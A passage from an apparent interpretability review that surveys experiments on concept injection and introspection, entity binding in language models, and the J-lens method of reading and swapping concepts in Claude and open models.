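Text can also push a model toward a concept without injection. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) compared injections with prompts that told the model it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often classified these prompts as injections. When the researchers added "manipulated text" as a possible answer, the models still couldn't reliably tell the prompts from injections.

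This supports the idea that the model has a general sense that something is unusual. But the text and the injection appeared on separate trials, so they didn't compete. When Lindsey injected an unrelated concept over the tokens of a sentence, Claude models could often repeat the sentence when asked for the text and name the concept when asked for a thought. Which signal the model uses seems to depend on the question, much as it depended on the prompt in some of the image conflicts.

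In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) showed vision-language models a picture and injected a concept in the same trial. They asked the models to name the main visible object, say whether there was an injected thought, and identify that thought. With a blank grey picture, Gemma 3 27B detected 44.7% of 150 injected concepts. On 34.7% of trials, it also named the concept without claiming to see it. In 972 trials without an injection, it reported one only three times.

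To control for drift, the researchers kept the injection the same but asked Gemma for the first word that came to mind, without mentioning injected thoughts. Gemma gave the exact concept only 3.3% of the time, compared with 31.3% when asked about thoughts. Drift alone therefore can't explain most of Gemma's correct answers, unless asking about thoughts makes the model much easier to steer. Qwen3.5-4B showed the opposite pattern, naming the concept on 21.3% of trials when asked for any word and on 0.7% when asked about thoughts.

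When the picture showed an unrelated object, Gemma usually named the object correctly, but its detection of the injected concept fell to 15.3% and correct reports fell to 2.7%. With the injection at layer 33 instead of 37, detection stayed at 45%, and the model reported both the object and the concept correctly on 9% of trials. The researchers traced the picture's effect to layers 15 to 25, so by the time of the injection, the picture had probably changed the activations that the model would use for its report.

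As the injection got stronger, the model more often mistook the injected concept for something it saw. With the grey picture, it claimed to see the concept on 0% of trials when the added vector was 10% as long as the activation, 22.7% at 20%, and 51% at 40%. Injecting a concept at the image's tokens could also make the model describe the concept as visible, with few or no reports of a thought. Those injections used vectors extracted from images and a different layer, so token position was not the only difference. Still, both results show that an injected concept can influence the model's answer while the model misidentifies the concept's source.

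### Comparing words with vectors

Even when the model's answer clearly follows either the injected concept or the one in the prompt, we can't tell which signal was stronger. The researcher chooses the injected vector's length and layer, but a word or picture has no comparable measure of strength, and its effects spread across many tokens and layers. The researcher could measure how far the activation extends along the prompted concept's direction at the injection site, but the model might rely on a copy of that concept at another token.

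A sweep of injection strengths can still be useful. Suppose the prompt always mentions oceans, and the researcher raises the strength of "bread" until the model names the two concepts equally often. The strength needed to balance them is specific to that prompt and vector. But if it doubles when the researcher injects at another layer, a unit of injection there has about half the effect against the same text. Repeating the test with "bread" in the prompt and "oceans" in the vector would show how much the result depends on the concepts.

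The text-priming control in *Steering Awareness* comes close to such a sweep. Raising the vector's strength eightfold increased detection by 14 percentage points, but the model did not name the rival concept even when the vector was weak, so there was no crossover to measure.

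## Two entities represented at one token

Two concepts can also end up in the same activation without any injection. In the text "Alice is tall. Bob is cool.", the activation at "cool" has to represent Bob's trait, but it may still contain Alice's. If it does, the model could answer a question about Alice from either her tokens or Bob's.

Researchers call the connection between an entity and its attributes a binding. Feng and Steinhardt (2024), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models add matching vectors, called binding IDs, at the positions of an entity and its attribute. Given "Alice", a model can then retrieve "tall" by finding the token with the same ID. This scheme works even if each token represents only one entity.

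### Reading two entities from one activation

Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, tested whether a single token can represent two entities. They wrote 10,000 prompts that each described eight characters, with four sentences per character. Each description implied one of 15 traits, such as brave or patient. They recorded Qwen3-32B's activation at layer 45 of 64, at the period after each sentence.

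An ordinary probe learns one direction per trait. That could miss Alice's trait on Bob's tokens if the model represents it there along a different direction. Bogdan and Lindsey therefore trained a "multi-slot" probe, which has several complete sets of trait classifiers, or slots. A router for each entity decides how much weight to give each slot at a given token. The predicted probabilities for an entity's trait are

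p = softmax(Σ_k α_k W_kᵀh)

where h is the activation, W_k holds the weights of slot k, and the α_k are the router's weights, which add up to 1. The softmax turns scores into probabilities. The training data specified each entity's trait but not which slot to use.

With four slots, one specialised in whichever entity the text was currently describing, and another in the previous one. The probe identified the current entity's trait almost perfectly and the previous entity's with high accuracy. Accuracy was lower for entities further back, except the first in the list, whose trait stayed readable throughout.

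| Overall accuracy | 1 slot | 2 slots | 3 slots | 4 slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 29.7% | 47.0% | 54.2% | 56.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29.7% | 46.6% | 51.0% | 51.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28.7% | 44.1% | 49.7% | 50.3% |

These averages look low because they include every entity described so far. With eight characters, there are 36 pairings of a description with an entity to recall, of which eight concern the current entity and seven the previous one. A probe that always got the current entity right and guessed the rest would score about 27%, and one that also got the previous entity right would score about 46%. The gain from the second slot is therefore about what we would expect from adding the previous entity.

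The probe weights for the two slots had a correlation of 0.11. If we treat this as a cosine, the directions are about 84 degrees apart. Which traits are similar also differs between the slots, so the previous-entity slot is not just a rotated copy of the current-entity slot. But probe weights only give directions for reading information from the activation, so the low correlation is better evidence that a probe can separate the two entities than that the model writes them in orthogonal directions.

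### Which questions depend on each slot

Bogdan and Lindsey then gave the model shorter lists, with one trait each for Zed, Alice, Bob, Carol, David and Elaine. In three of their four tasks they used patching, which copies activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another.

One task asked who came after Alice. The answer was Bob in the first prompt but David in a second, where Alice and Carol had swapped places. The researchers copied the activations at Bob's and David's tokens from the second prompt into the first. Bob's tokens then represented Carol as the previous entity, and David's represented Alice. This made "David" more likely and "Bob" less likely, so the model was using the previous-entity information.

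Another task asked for the name of the tall character, who was Alice in the original prompt and Carol in the second. Copying Bob's and David's activations created a conflict, because Alice's tokens still represented her as tall while David's now represented the previous entity, Carol, as tall. This patch had no effect on the answer, but copying Alice's and Carol's activations instead shifted the answer toward Carol.

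| Task | Changing the entity's own tokens | Changing the next entity's tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Who came after Alice? | large effect | clear effect |
| Do neighbouring characters have opposite traits? | more "yes" in both steering directions | "yes" rises or falls with the steering direction |
| Is anyone tall? | more "yes" | almost no effect |
| What is the tall character's name? | answer shifts | no effect |

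For the question about opposite traits, the researchers used steering because patching would also have copied any conflict the model had already detected. They added the vector for "the previous entity is uncool" and subtracted the one for "the previous entity is tall" at Bob's trait, "cool". This raised the probability of "yes" when they changed the input to the MLPs, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately, but not when they changed only the input to attention. The MLPs therefore seem to compare the two slots at Bob's token. Steering Alice's token made "yes" more likely whether the vector pointed toward or away from a conflict, which suggests that steering there mostly disrupted the model.

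### Why decodable information may not answer a direct question

The way attention retrieves information may explain this. An attention head compares a query vector at the current token with a key vector at each earlier token, and copies most from the tokens that match best. To check whether anyone is tall, the model may use a query that matches "the current entity is tall". Alice's tokens match this query well, but Bob's tokens match it poorly because they represent the same fact about Alice along an almost perpendicular direction.

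A query for the tall character that matched both slots could also cause errors. It would match Bob's tokens, and a head that copied the current entity's name from there would return "Bob". Such a query would add little, since the model can still attend to Alice's tokens. This explanation is plausible, but Bogdan and Lindsey did not test the queries directly.

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, found a similar reliance on retrieval. Their prompts described objects in seven boxes, said that some of the objects were moved, and then asked about one box. At the last token before CodeLlama-13B's answer, probes predicted whether an object was in that box with nearly 90% accuracy. Accuracy stayed below 30% for probes that predicted the location of every object. The model apparently gathers the relevant facts after the question is given,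 without keeping a record of every box.

Some sentences make it hard for a model to avoid storing two bindings at one token. In "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks," the word "food" is linked to both Alice and Bob. Bogdan and Lindsey asked models to complete sentences such as "Bob is the one who prepares". Qwen3-32B was barely above chance, and much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, regularly made mistakes. Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. They also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where the two names give the model separate places to store the bindings.

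A model can average 75% on this test while storing only one binding at each object, because it gets two of the four questions right and guesses the other two. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were the exceptions, succeeding most consistently. They might combine each person and verb into a single vector, link them through slots, or spread the two bindings over neighbouring tokens. The experiment measured only their answers, so it can't show which of these they do, or whether they would use the previous-entity slot for a direct question.

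### Three retrieval cues in conflict

*Slot Machines* compares two copies of a fact at different tokens. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, instead studied a conflict within the activation at the last token of a question. They tested three ways in which a model could retrieve a bound entity:

- The positional cue is the place of the relevant group in the list.
- The lexical cue is the entity named in the question.
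- The reflexive cue is a direct pointer to the answer's own token.

Normally all three lead to the same answer. To separate them, the researchers paired two prompts:

| Place in list | Original prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

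The correct answer is "tea" for the original prompt and "pie" for the second. The researchers copied the last token's activation from the second prompt into the original one, at a layer where the model had gathered the cues but not yet retrieved the answer. In the second prompt, Ann is in place 2. If the model follows that position, it outputs "jam", which is in place 2 of the original. If it looks for Ann, it outputs "ale". If it follows the pointer to "pie", it outputs "pie", and if the copied activation has no effect, it still outputs "tea".

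The patch might have produced "pie" by copying the answer itself instead of a pointer. The researchers checked this by replacing "pie" in the second prompt with "cod", which did not appear in the original prompt. The model then did not answer "cod", as we would expect if the pointer had nothing to point to. One layer later, the same patch did make the model answer "cod", so by then the activation contained the answer itself.

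A reflexive pointer is useful because attention in these models can only look backward. In "Tim loves tea", the token "Tim" comes before "tea", so it can't contain any information about tea. The model therefore can't answer "Who loves tea?" by searching for a "Tim" token marked with "tea", but it can store a pointer to Tim at "tea" and follow it back.

### How the answer changes with list position

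The main experiments used lists of 20 groups. In Gemma 2 2B, the positional cue determined nearly all answers when it pointed to the first or last group, but only about 20% when it pointed to the middle of the list. The other answers for middle positions followed the lexical or reflexive cue, or named an item near the indicated position. The main alternative to position was the reflexive cue when the question asked for the first item in a group, and the lexical cue when it asked for the last. The general pattern held in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Tang and colleagues also found a stronger positional effect for objects introduced late in the text.

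Models still retrieve entities from the middle of the list despite the weaker positional cue. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, in *How LMs Use Pointers to Bind and Retrieve Entities*, report that accuracy on unmodified prompts stays above 98% as the list grows. The cues normally agree, so the other two can make up for an imprecise position.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarised the competition in a simple causal model. It gives the item in group i the score

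Y_i = w_pos·N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex[i_L]·1{i = i_L} + w_ref[i_R]·1{i = i_R}

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive cues point to. The lexical and reflexive cues each add to the score of a single group, by an amount that depends on the group's place in the list. The positional cue adds a bell curve N centred on i_P, whose width σ also depends on i_P's place in the list. The probabilities are the softmax of these scores.

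The weight w_pos is the same everywhere, so in this model the positional cue loses influence by spreading out. Suppose w_pos is 20 and the lexical weight is 5. With σ = 1, the positional term peaks at about 8 and outweighs the lexical cue. With σ = 4, it peaks at only about 2, so the lexical cue is stronger.

The researchers ran 150 interventions for each of the 8,000 combinations of i_P, i_L and i_R, and fitted the causal model to 70% of the averaged results. Its predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the language model's probabilities on the held-out combinations. The reported 95% agreement is this similarity between averaged probability distributions, not the share of individual answers that the causal model predicts correctly.

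A model that uses only position and puts all the probability on one group scored 0.44. That is worse than the 0.50 for giving every group the same probability, because a confident wrong prediction costs more than an uncertain one. The table shows what happened when the researchers removed one cue at a time:

| Requested item's place in its group | All three cues | No positional cue | No lexical cue | No reflexive cue |
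|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| Middle | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Last | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.92 |

The equation only adds the cues, so it doesn't capture how they interact. When the lexical and positional cues pointed to nearby groups, the lexical effect became stronger and the positional effect weaker. A reflexive cue near the lexical one suppressed the lexical effect.

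### A slot in the activation and a place in the text

Both studies show that location matters, but in one, location means a slot, which is a set of directions within one activation, and in the other it means where an entity appears in the text.

In the list experiment, all three cues are in the same activation at the same layer. Moving the target from the first group to the tenth changes how precisely the positional cue identifies one group, but not where later layers find the cues. Probe results support this, since activations for groups in the middle of the list overlap and are hard to tell apart. The effect of the target's position in the text is therefore closer to a difference in signal strength than to a difference in access.

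In *Slot Machines*, Alice's trait is in the current-entity slot on Alice's tokens and in the previous-entity slot on Bob's, so the slot and the token change together. When patching Alice's tokens works and patching Bob's doesn't, the reason could be the slot, the token or both. Patching also replaces the whole activation, including anything outside the two slots. A cleaner test would add "the current entity is tall" and "the previous entity is tall" to Bob's token on separate trials, using vectors of equal length. If the model output that someone is tall only when the first vector was added, the slot would be responsible.

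### Wrong location or weak signal

Neither study equalises the strength of the competing signals. The patches copy each signal at its natural strength. Bogdan and Lindsey multiplied both kinds of steering vector by 0.1, but the original vectors may have had different lengths. In the causal model of list retrieval, the fitted weights combine each cue's strength with its gain.

Alice's trait on Bob's tokens may therefore go unused because it is too weak. As with the losing visual cues, high probe accuracy doesn't rule this out. Attention can also make a moderate difference in strength look like a complete lack of access. A head's attention to a token is proportional to the exponential of the token's matching score. Against 60 irrelevant tokens with a score of 0, a token with a score of 6 would get 87% of the attention, while a token with a score of 2 would get 11%. If the lower-scoring token's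 signal is also a third as strong, the head copies about one twenty-fourth as much of it.

The best evidence against a weak signal is that the model can use the previous-entity slot for other questions. Patching Bob's and David's tokens at natural strength changed who came after Alice. But that test depended on names, while the failed ones depended on traits. The test for opposite traits used traits but added extra signal at every layer. Bogdan and Lindsey also mention that steering the previous-entity slot had no effect when the model recited the whole list, though they don't give the strength. Together, these results make a mismatch between slot and question more likely than a weak signal, but testing a range of signal strengths could still overturn that conclusion.

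Evidence from other models suggests that a larger signal doesn't always have more influence. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tested six Pythia language models at eight points in training. Probes could read the target variable almost perfectly from the first point onward. The signal along the probe's direction then grew by a factor of up to 57 with training and model size. Yet in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training stage, adding a vector along this direction had no more effect than adding random vectors of the same length. Only one of the other five showed a positive effect. A weak signal is a poor explanation for these results, but the model may use a different direction from the probe's.

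Information can also go unused when two cues in ordinary text conflict. In "John promised Mary to leave", John is the one leaving, although Mary is the nearer noun. Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, found that Qwen3-14B chose the right paraphrase for only 14 of 24 such sentences, while a probe identified the right person every time. When the nearer noun was correct, the model got 23 of 24 right. The probe's perfect score is probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the layer and combination of tokens where it did best. The gap is still large, but a weak signal for the correct person could explain it as easily as a signal in the wrong place.

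Removing a decodable signal can show more clearly than decoding it whether a model uses it, but removal can also miss how the model uses information. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers to close nested brackets. Removing the directions that encoded nesting depth had almost no effect on accuracy. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket reduced accuracy by about 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a random connection. Further interventions showed that the depth directions did help compute where the attention went. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the opposite mismatch in vision transformers that count objects, where patching some middle-layer tokens changed the answer even though probes could recover little about the count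 from them.

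## Swapping a concept inside and outside the J-space

In the entity experiments, a signal's slot changed together with its token, and the researchers did not match the strengths of the competing signals. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* comes closer to separating strength from location. Gurnee and colleagues split a concept's vector into two parts, gave the parts equal length, and swapped each in turn for the corresponding part of a rival concept's vector. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and number its layers from 0 to 100, so layer 38 is 38% of the way through the model.

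### The J-lens

The split depends on a set of directions that correspond to words. To find them, Gurnee and colleagues measure how a small change in the residual stream at one token affects the final residual stream at that token and at later ones. They compute the matrix of these sensitivities (the Jacobian) and average it over token positions and 1,000 text sequences:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t

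Here ℓ is the layer, t is the position of the change and t′ is the position of the effect. Multiplying J_ℓ by the matrix that turns the final residual stream into token scores gives one row for each token in the vocabulary. Each row is a J-lens vector, the direction at layer ℓ that, on average, most increases the model's tendency to output the row's token now or later.

The averaging matters because a concept has different effects in different prompts. In a prompt about how many legs a spider has, pushing the activation along the model's "spider" direction makes "8" more likely, while in a prompt about venom it makes other words more likely. Averaging dilutes these prompt-specific effects and keeps the direction's general tendency to make the model output "spider".

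To read an activation, a researcher ranks all tokens by how well their J-lens vectors match it. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" ranks highly in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. The readings are mostly noise before about layer 38 and mainly reflect the next token after about layer 92.

### Why the J-space is not a subspace

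There are more J-lens vectors than dimensions in the residual stream, and together they usually span all of it. Some combination of them can therefore reproduce any activation exactly, so if we defined the J-space as their span, nothing would lie outside it.

Gurnee and colleagues instead allow only combinations of a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, with no negative coefficients. An activation's J-space component is the combination closest to the activation. They approximate it with gradient pursuit, an algorithm that selects vectors step by step and adjusts their coefficients. The remainder is the activation minus this component.

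Suppose there are three dimensions, with one J-lens vector along each axis, and a combination can use only two of them. The J-space is then three quarter-planes, one between each pair of positive axes. It contains (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) but not their sum, (1, 1, 1), which needs all three vectors. It doesn't contain (−1, 0, 0) either. A subspace containing the three vectors would include both (1, 1, 1) and (−1, 0, 0). In general, each allowed choice of vectors defines a cone, and the J-space is the union of all the cones. A commenter on the LessWrong post *a global workspace in language models* describes meeting several people who were confused about this, at least one of whom had assumed that the J-space was a subspace.

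In the example, the activation (3, 2, 1) has the J-space component (3, 2, 0) and the remainder (0, 0, 1), which points along the third J-lens vector. So the part of an activation outside the J-space can still contain some signal that the J-lens would read. Here, the remainder is outside only because the combination was limited to two vectors.

### What a swap changes and what it leaves behind

To exchange two concepts, Gurnee and colleagues use what they call patching in lens coordinates. They put the J-lens vectors of the old and new concepts into a matrix V, find the activation's coordinates c along the two vectors, and exchange them:

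c = V⁺h

h ← h + V(σ(c) − c)

V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, and σ swaps the two numbers in c.

Suppose the two vectors have length one and a cosine similarity of 0.2, and the activation contains 5 units of "soccer" and 1 of "rugby". Its projections onto the two directions are 5.2 and 2, because each includes part of the other concept. The pseudoinverse corrects for this overlap and recovers 5 and 1. After the swap, the activation contains 1 unit of "soccer" and 5 of "rugby", and the component orthogonal to both vectors is unchanged.

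The swap creates a conflict because it changes only two dimensions out of thousands. Any information about soccer in the other dimensions is still there, and later layers could use it. When Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and then name it, it answered "Soccer" without the swap and "Rugby" after a swap at every token.

Swaps also work on concepts the model never mentions. On the prompt about legs, swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from "8" to "6". Across 50 such prompts, which require the model to infer an unstated intermediate concept, the swap made the new concept's answer the most likely one on 54% of trials in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

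Signal strength still affects swaps inside the J-space because the new concept takes on the old one's coordinate, so a weakly represented old concept produces a weak new one. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with questions about countries, months, animals and number words. The swap succeeded on 76 of 192 trials, and on 101 when they doubled its strength. At normal strength, it succeeded on 42 of 48 trials with countries and none of the 48 with number words. The activations matched the J-lens vectors best for countries and worst for number words.

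### Equal pushes inside and outside

These swaps show that the J-space can determine the output, but not that it is a better location than the rest of the activation. To compare the two, Gurnee and colleagues extracted concept vectors with Lindsey's "Tell me about {word}" method, which does not use the J-lens. They then used 16 J-lens vectors to split each concept vector into a J-space component and a remainder.

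The J-space component accounted for only 6–7% of a typical vector's variance. If we read this as its share of the squared length, the remainder is nearly four times as long as the component. To remove this advantage in length, the researchers rescaled all the changes to the same magnitude and repeated the test in which the model thinks of an item and names it.

The two-hop test used a different vector for each unstated intermediate concept. The vector for China, for example, was the average activation over prompts that implied China through different clues and asked different questions about it, minus the average over all the intermediate concepts. The J-space component of these vectors, now built from 25 J-lens vectors, typically explained 10–15% of the variance.

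| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item: new item in the top five | Two-hop question: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Pure J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-lens coordinates clamped | 0% | 6% |

In the naming test, changes of equal size had very different effects, so size can't explain which concept the output followed. But the new item started outside the top ten and only had to reach the top five, so the original item could still have been the model's first choice. The two-hop test is stricter because the new answer had to come first. However, the paper doesn't specify that the changes in that test were equal in size, as it does for the naming test, so the two-hop result is weaker evidence about strength.

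The researchers also injected each part of the vector into the user's message and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. This bears on what allows a model to name an injected concept, which the earlier introspection experiments left open. They tested a range of strengths and compared the conditions at the strength that worked best for each. The J-space component produced correct reports nearly as often as the pure J-lens vectors did. The remainder produced few correct reports, even at several times the strength.

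This is the closest the study comes to testing whether more strength can make up for a poor location. Over the range tested, extra strength mostly could not. But each trial injected only one concept, so the remainder never competed with another concept in the J-space. The results therefore don't include a crossover that could distinguish unequal gain from a gate.

When the researchers injected "lightning" into the user's message, the model mentioned lightning only when it reached the point of naming the thought, so its reports are hard to explain as drift toward the injected word. The reports also depended on a small set of attention heads that copy J-space content between tokens. Turning off the 1% of heads that copy this content most strongly cut the rate of correct reports from 0.54 to 0.09, while turning off random heads from the same layers did not reduce it.

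### Blocking the route back into the J-space

The remainder had some effect, especially in the two-hop test, where it changed 28% of answers. It might affect the output directly, or later layers might use it to compute the new concept and write that concept into the J-space. Clamping can distinguish these possibilities.

Suppose the original concept is China and the researchers swap the remainder to France. In the ordinary version, later layers can change the J-space to match. In the clamped version, the researchers hold the relevant J-lens coordinates at their values from the unmodified run, at every token and layer. Clamping reduced the success rate from 28% to 6%, so about four-fifths of the remainder's effect seems to have passed through the J-space.

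The clamped test also provides half of a crossed design. With France in the J-space and China in the remainder, the model gave France's answer on 61% of trials. With the locations reversed and the J-space held fixed, it gave France's answer on 6%. In both cases, the output tended to match the concept in the J-space.

The two halves of the experiment are not fully symmetrical. The prompt always implied China, which helps China in both conditions. Clamping also restores the old coordinates at every layer, so it may be a stronger intervention than a single change that later layers can modify. The experiment is strong evidence that the J-space is on the path to the answer, but the gap between 61% and 6% does not measure how much more influence the J-space has.

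### Tasks that follow the swap and tasks that ignore it

Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping a concept in the J-space affects some tasks and not others, even when the tasks rely on the same information. If the J-space were simply where the strongest signals end up, we might expect the swap to affect every task that uses the concept.

They gave the model eight passages whose language was obvious but never named. For a Spanish passage, they exchanged "Spanish" for "French" at the tokens of the question:

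| Task | Normal response | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Say "hello" in that language | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | fluent Spanish | fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes partway through | Yes | Yes |

For the last question, the researchers inserted a French sentence into the Spanish passage, and the model still detected it after the swap. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens readings about equally often in all the tasks, so its appearance there did not mean the model was using it.

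The researchers got a similar result with character counts. A model that continues text with fixed-width lines has to track the length of each line. In 11 passages, they swapped the J-lens coordinates of numbers in the forties for those of numbers in the sixties. In one example, this changed the model's stated count from "46" to "65". When asked for only the first letter of the number, the model changed its answer from "F" to "S". But when the model continued the passage, it broke the line in the same place as before.

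These two experiments support each other because each has a weakness that the other avoids. In the language test, the swap covered only the question, so the model could still have read the language from the passage's tokens when it continued the text. The difference between tasks might come from which tokens each task uses. In the counting test, the swap covered every token, but the J-lens showed almost no numbers while the model was continuing the text, so there was little for the swap to exchange. This would explain why the swap failed, but it also shows that the model can use a line's length without representing the number in the J-space.

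A written instruction can also change the concept represented inside the J-space while barely affecting the one outside it. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was Python. "Python" rose sharply in the J-lens readings, but a probe for the programming language, with its J-space component removed, gave nearly the same reading as before. Across four kinds of property, with 24 examples of each, such instructions typically moved the J-lens measure by several standard deviations and left the probe reading within about one standard deviation of normal. Examples that really had the property moved the probe reading by three to six standard deviations.

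In the reverse case, past-tense sentences moved the tense probe by six standard deviations, but the word "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking. These results show the two parts can change separately. They don't show which part would determine the model's answer if the two conflicted, because the model had no task in which imagined Python and actual JavaScript called for different answers.

The effect of a J-lens vector also depends on its layer. In another test, a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower implied France, and the researchers asked the model to name either that country or a different one. They removed the "France" J-lens vector at early layers (38–54) or late ones (75–92), and did the same for the other concepts in a set of 63 items. Removing it at late layers made the model less likely to say "France" on either question. Removing it at early layers had almost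 no effect when the model was asked to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different country. An equally large change to another country's vector increased these errors only slightly.

The model therefore seems to use the early signal to store what to avoid and the late signal to select its next word. A concept can have opposite effects at different layers, which a single number for its strength would not show.

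A broader test removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each token, except those for words the model was about to say. The strongest setting reduced accuracy on two-hop questions to nearly zero but barely affected sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions. Accuracy on maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, perhaps because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results in the J-space.

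### The circularity objection

J-lens vectors are by definition the directions with the greatest average effect on what the model says. It is therefore unsurprising that changing them affects what the model says, and that the remainder, which lacks the most active of these directions, has less effect. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes some connection with verbal reports inevitable.

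*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) makes the connection more precise by treating the J-lens as an expectation over the outputs the model is about to produce and linking it to the best linear readout of those outputs. The link depends on Stein's lemma. For a normally distributed variable x, the average slope of a function equals the slope of the best straight-line prediction of the function from x.

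For example, if x is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the function x³ has slope 3x², which averages 3. The best straight line through x³ also has slope 3, because the average of x·x³ is 3. If activations were normally distributed, a J-lens vector would therefore be both the direction that changes a word's score most on average and the direction that best predicts that score. Real activations are not, so the match is only approximate.

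The objection is strongest for the test in which the model names an item. To make the model say "Rugby", the researchers increase the signal that best promotes the word "Rugby". If a small component has a large effect, that may only show that the researchers selected for a large effect. The same concern applies to the experiment by Gao and colleagues, in which a small part of a steering vector kept nearly all of the vector's effect.

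Clamping partly answers this objection. It doesn't help much in the naming test, because blocking the directions that promote a word should stop the model from saying that word, wherever the signal came from. It is more informative in the two-hop test, where the clamped concept was the unstated country and the output was a fact about that country. A direction chosen because it promotes the word "France" did not have to be the one the model uses to work out France's capital.

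The results on silent reasoning are a better reply for the same reason. The "ant" vector promotes the word "ant", but swapping it in changed the answer to "6", possibly because the vector already contains some of the signal for "6". Gurnee and colleagues checked this by also swapping the answers directly, at different depths. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swaps of the answer. If the "ant" vector worked only because it contained some of the signal for "6", both swaps should have worked at the same depth.

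Some of the task dissociations answer the objection better than others. The continuation stayed in Spanish, but this is weak evidence because a push toward the word "French" need not affect a text where that word wouldn't appear anyway. The change from García Márquez to Victor Hugo is more convincing because the model used the swapped language to find an author.

The best reply is the test in which the model had to avoid naming France. Removing the "France" vector at an early layer made the model say "France" more often. By definition, this vector makes the word more likely on average, so if that were all it did, removing it should have made the word less likely. The vector must therefore have another role, which the method for finding it did not build in.

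These replies make it unlikely that the results are only a product of the definition. They don't rule out that J-lens directions simply have high gain for many later computations, as well as for words. In that case the J-space would still be a privileged location because signals there have more effect per unit, but signals outside it could also influence the output.

### Tests on open models

Other researchers have tested the J-lens on models with public weights. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) covers 19 language models with between 410 million and 14 billion parameters. In 18 of them, adding a word's J-lens vector about halfway through the model made that word the most likely of 1,500 candidates for 92–100% of the words tested. In the other model, Qwen3-8B, this worked for 52% of the words at that depth and 98.7% at 73% of the model's depth.

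The vectors also changed the scores of other words roughly as their geometry predicted. The average rank correlation was 0.70, compared with at most 0.04 when the researchers shuffled the words. This confirms that J-lens vectors work as steering directions in many models. But the circularity objection applies most directly to this result, and the experiment did not compare J-space components with remainders.

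*MicroLens* (2026) shows that a swap's layer and token matter too. One prompt asked for the opposite of "undue". Swapping "undue" for "rural" made the model answer "urban", but only at layers 18 to 20. At layer 12, the J-lens did not yet detect either word at that token. From layer 21 onward, changing the token had no effect because later tokens had already copied its information. The swap between "comfortable" and "unfold" failed at every layer because the J-lens first ranked "comfortable" highly at layer 23, after the information had been copied.

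A failed swap therefore doesn't show that a concept was in the wrong part of the activation. The right signal might have been present at the right token, but too late for later tokens to use it.

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, come closest to a fully crossed test, and their results suggest the opposite. They gave models arithmetic problems along with a suggested answer. For example, one prompt asked for 4 × 28 + 15 and said that a calculator showed 137 (the correct answer is 127). They then compared a run where the model adopted the suggested value with one where it did not.

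At the token where the model makes its decision, they split both activations into a J-space component, again using 25 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. If P(h) is the J-space component of h, the two mixed activations are

h_J = h_adopt + P(h_reject) − P(h_adopt)

h_R = h_reject + P(h_adopt) − P(h_reject)

The first takes only its J-space component from the run that rejected the suggestion. The second takes only its remainder from that run. The table shows how often the model adopted the suggested value, out of 60 problems:

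| Part taken from the rejecting run | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 25 |
| Whole activation | 0 | 13 |
| J-space component | 28 | 25 |
| Remainder | 0 | 15 |

Swapping the J-space component changed nothing, while swapping the rest of the activation had the full effect in Llama and 83% of it in Qwen. Kawada and Kellis got the same result with anywhere from 5 to 200 J-lens vectors, so it was not due to 25 being too few. The J-lens readings contained relevant words, such as "incorrectly" and "instead", but these did not affect whether the model adopted the value.

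This is good evidence that the J-space does not control every decision. It doesn't directly contradict the results from Claude, because the tests differ in several ways, most importantly in signal strength. Gurnee and colleagues gave the J-space component and the remainder equal magnitude in the naming test, whereas Kawada and Kellis swapped them at their natural sizes. In Claude, the J-space component never explains more than about 10% of the variance of a whole activation. If Llama and Qwen are similar, the remainder was much larger than the J-space component in Kawada and Kellis's test.

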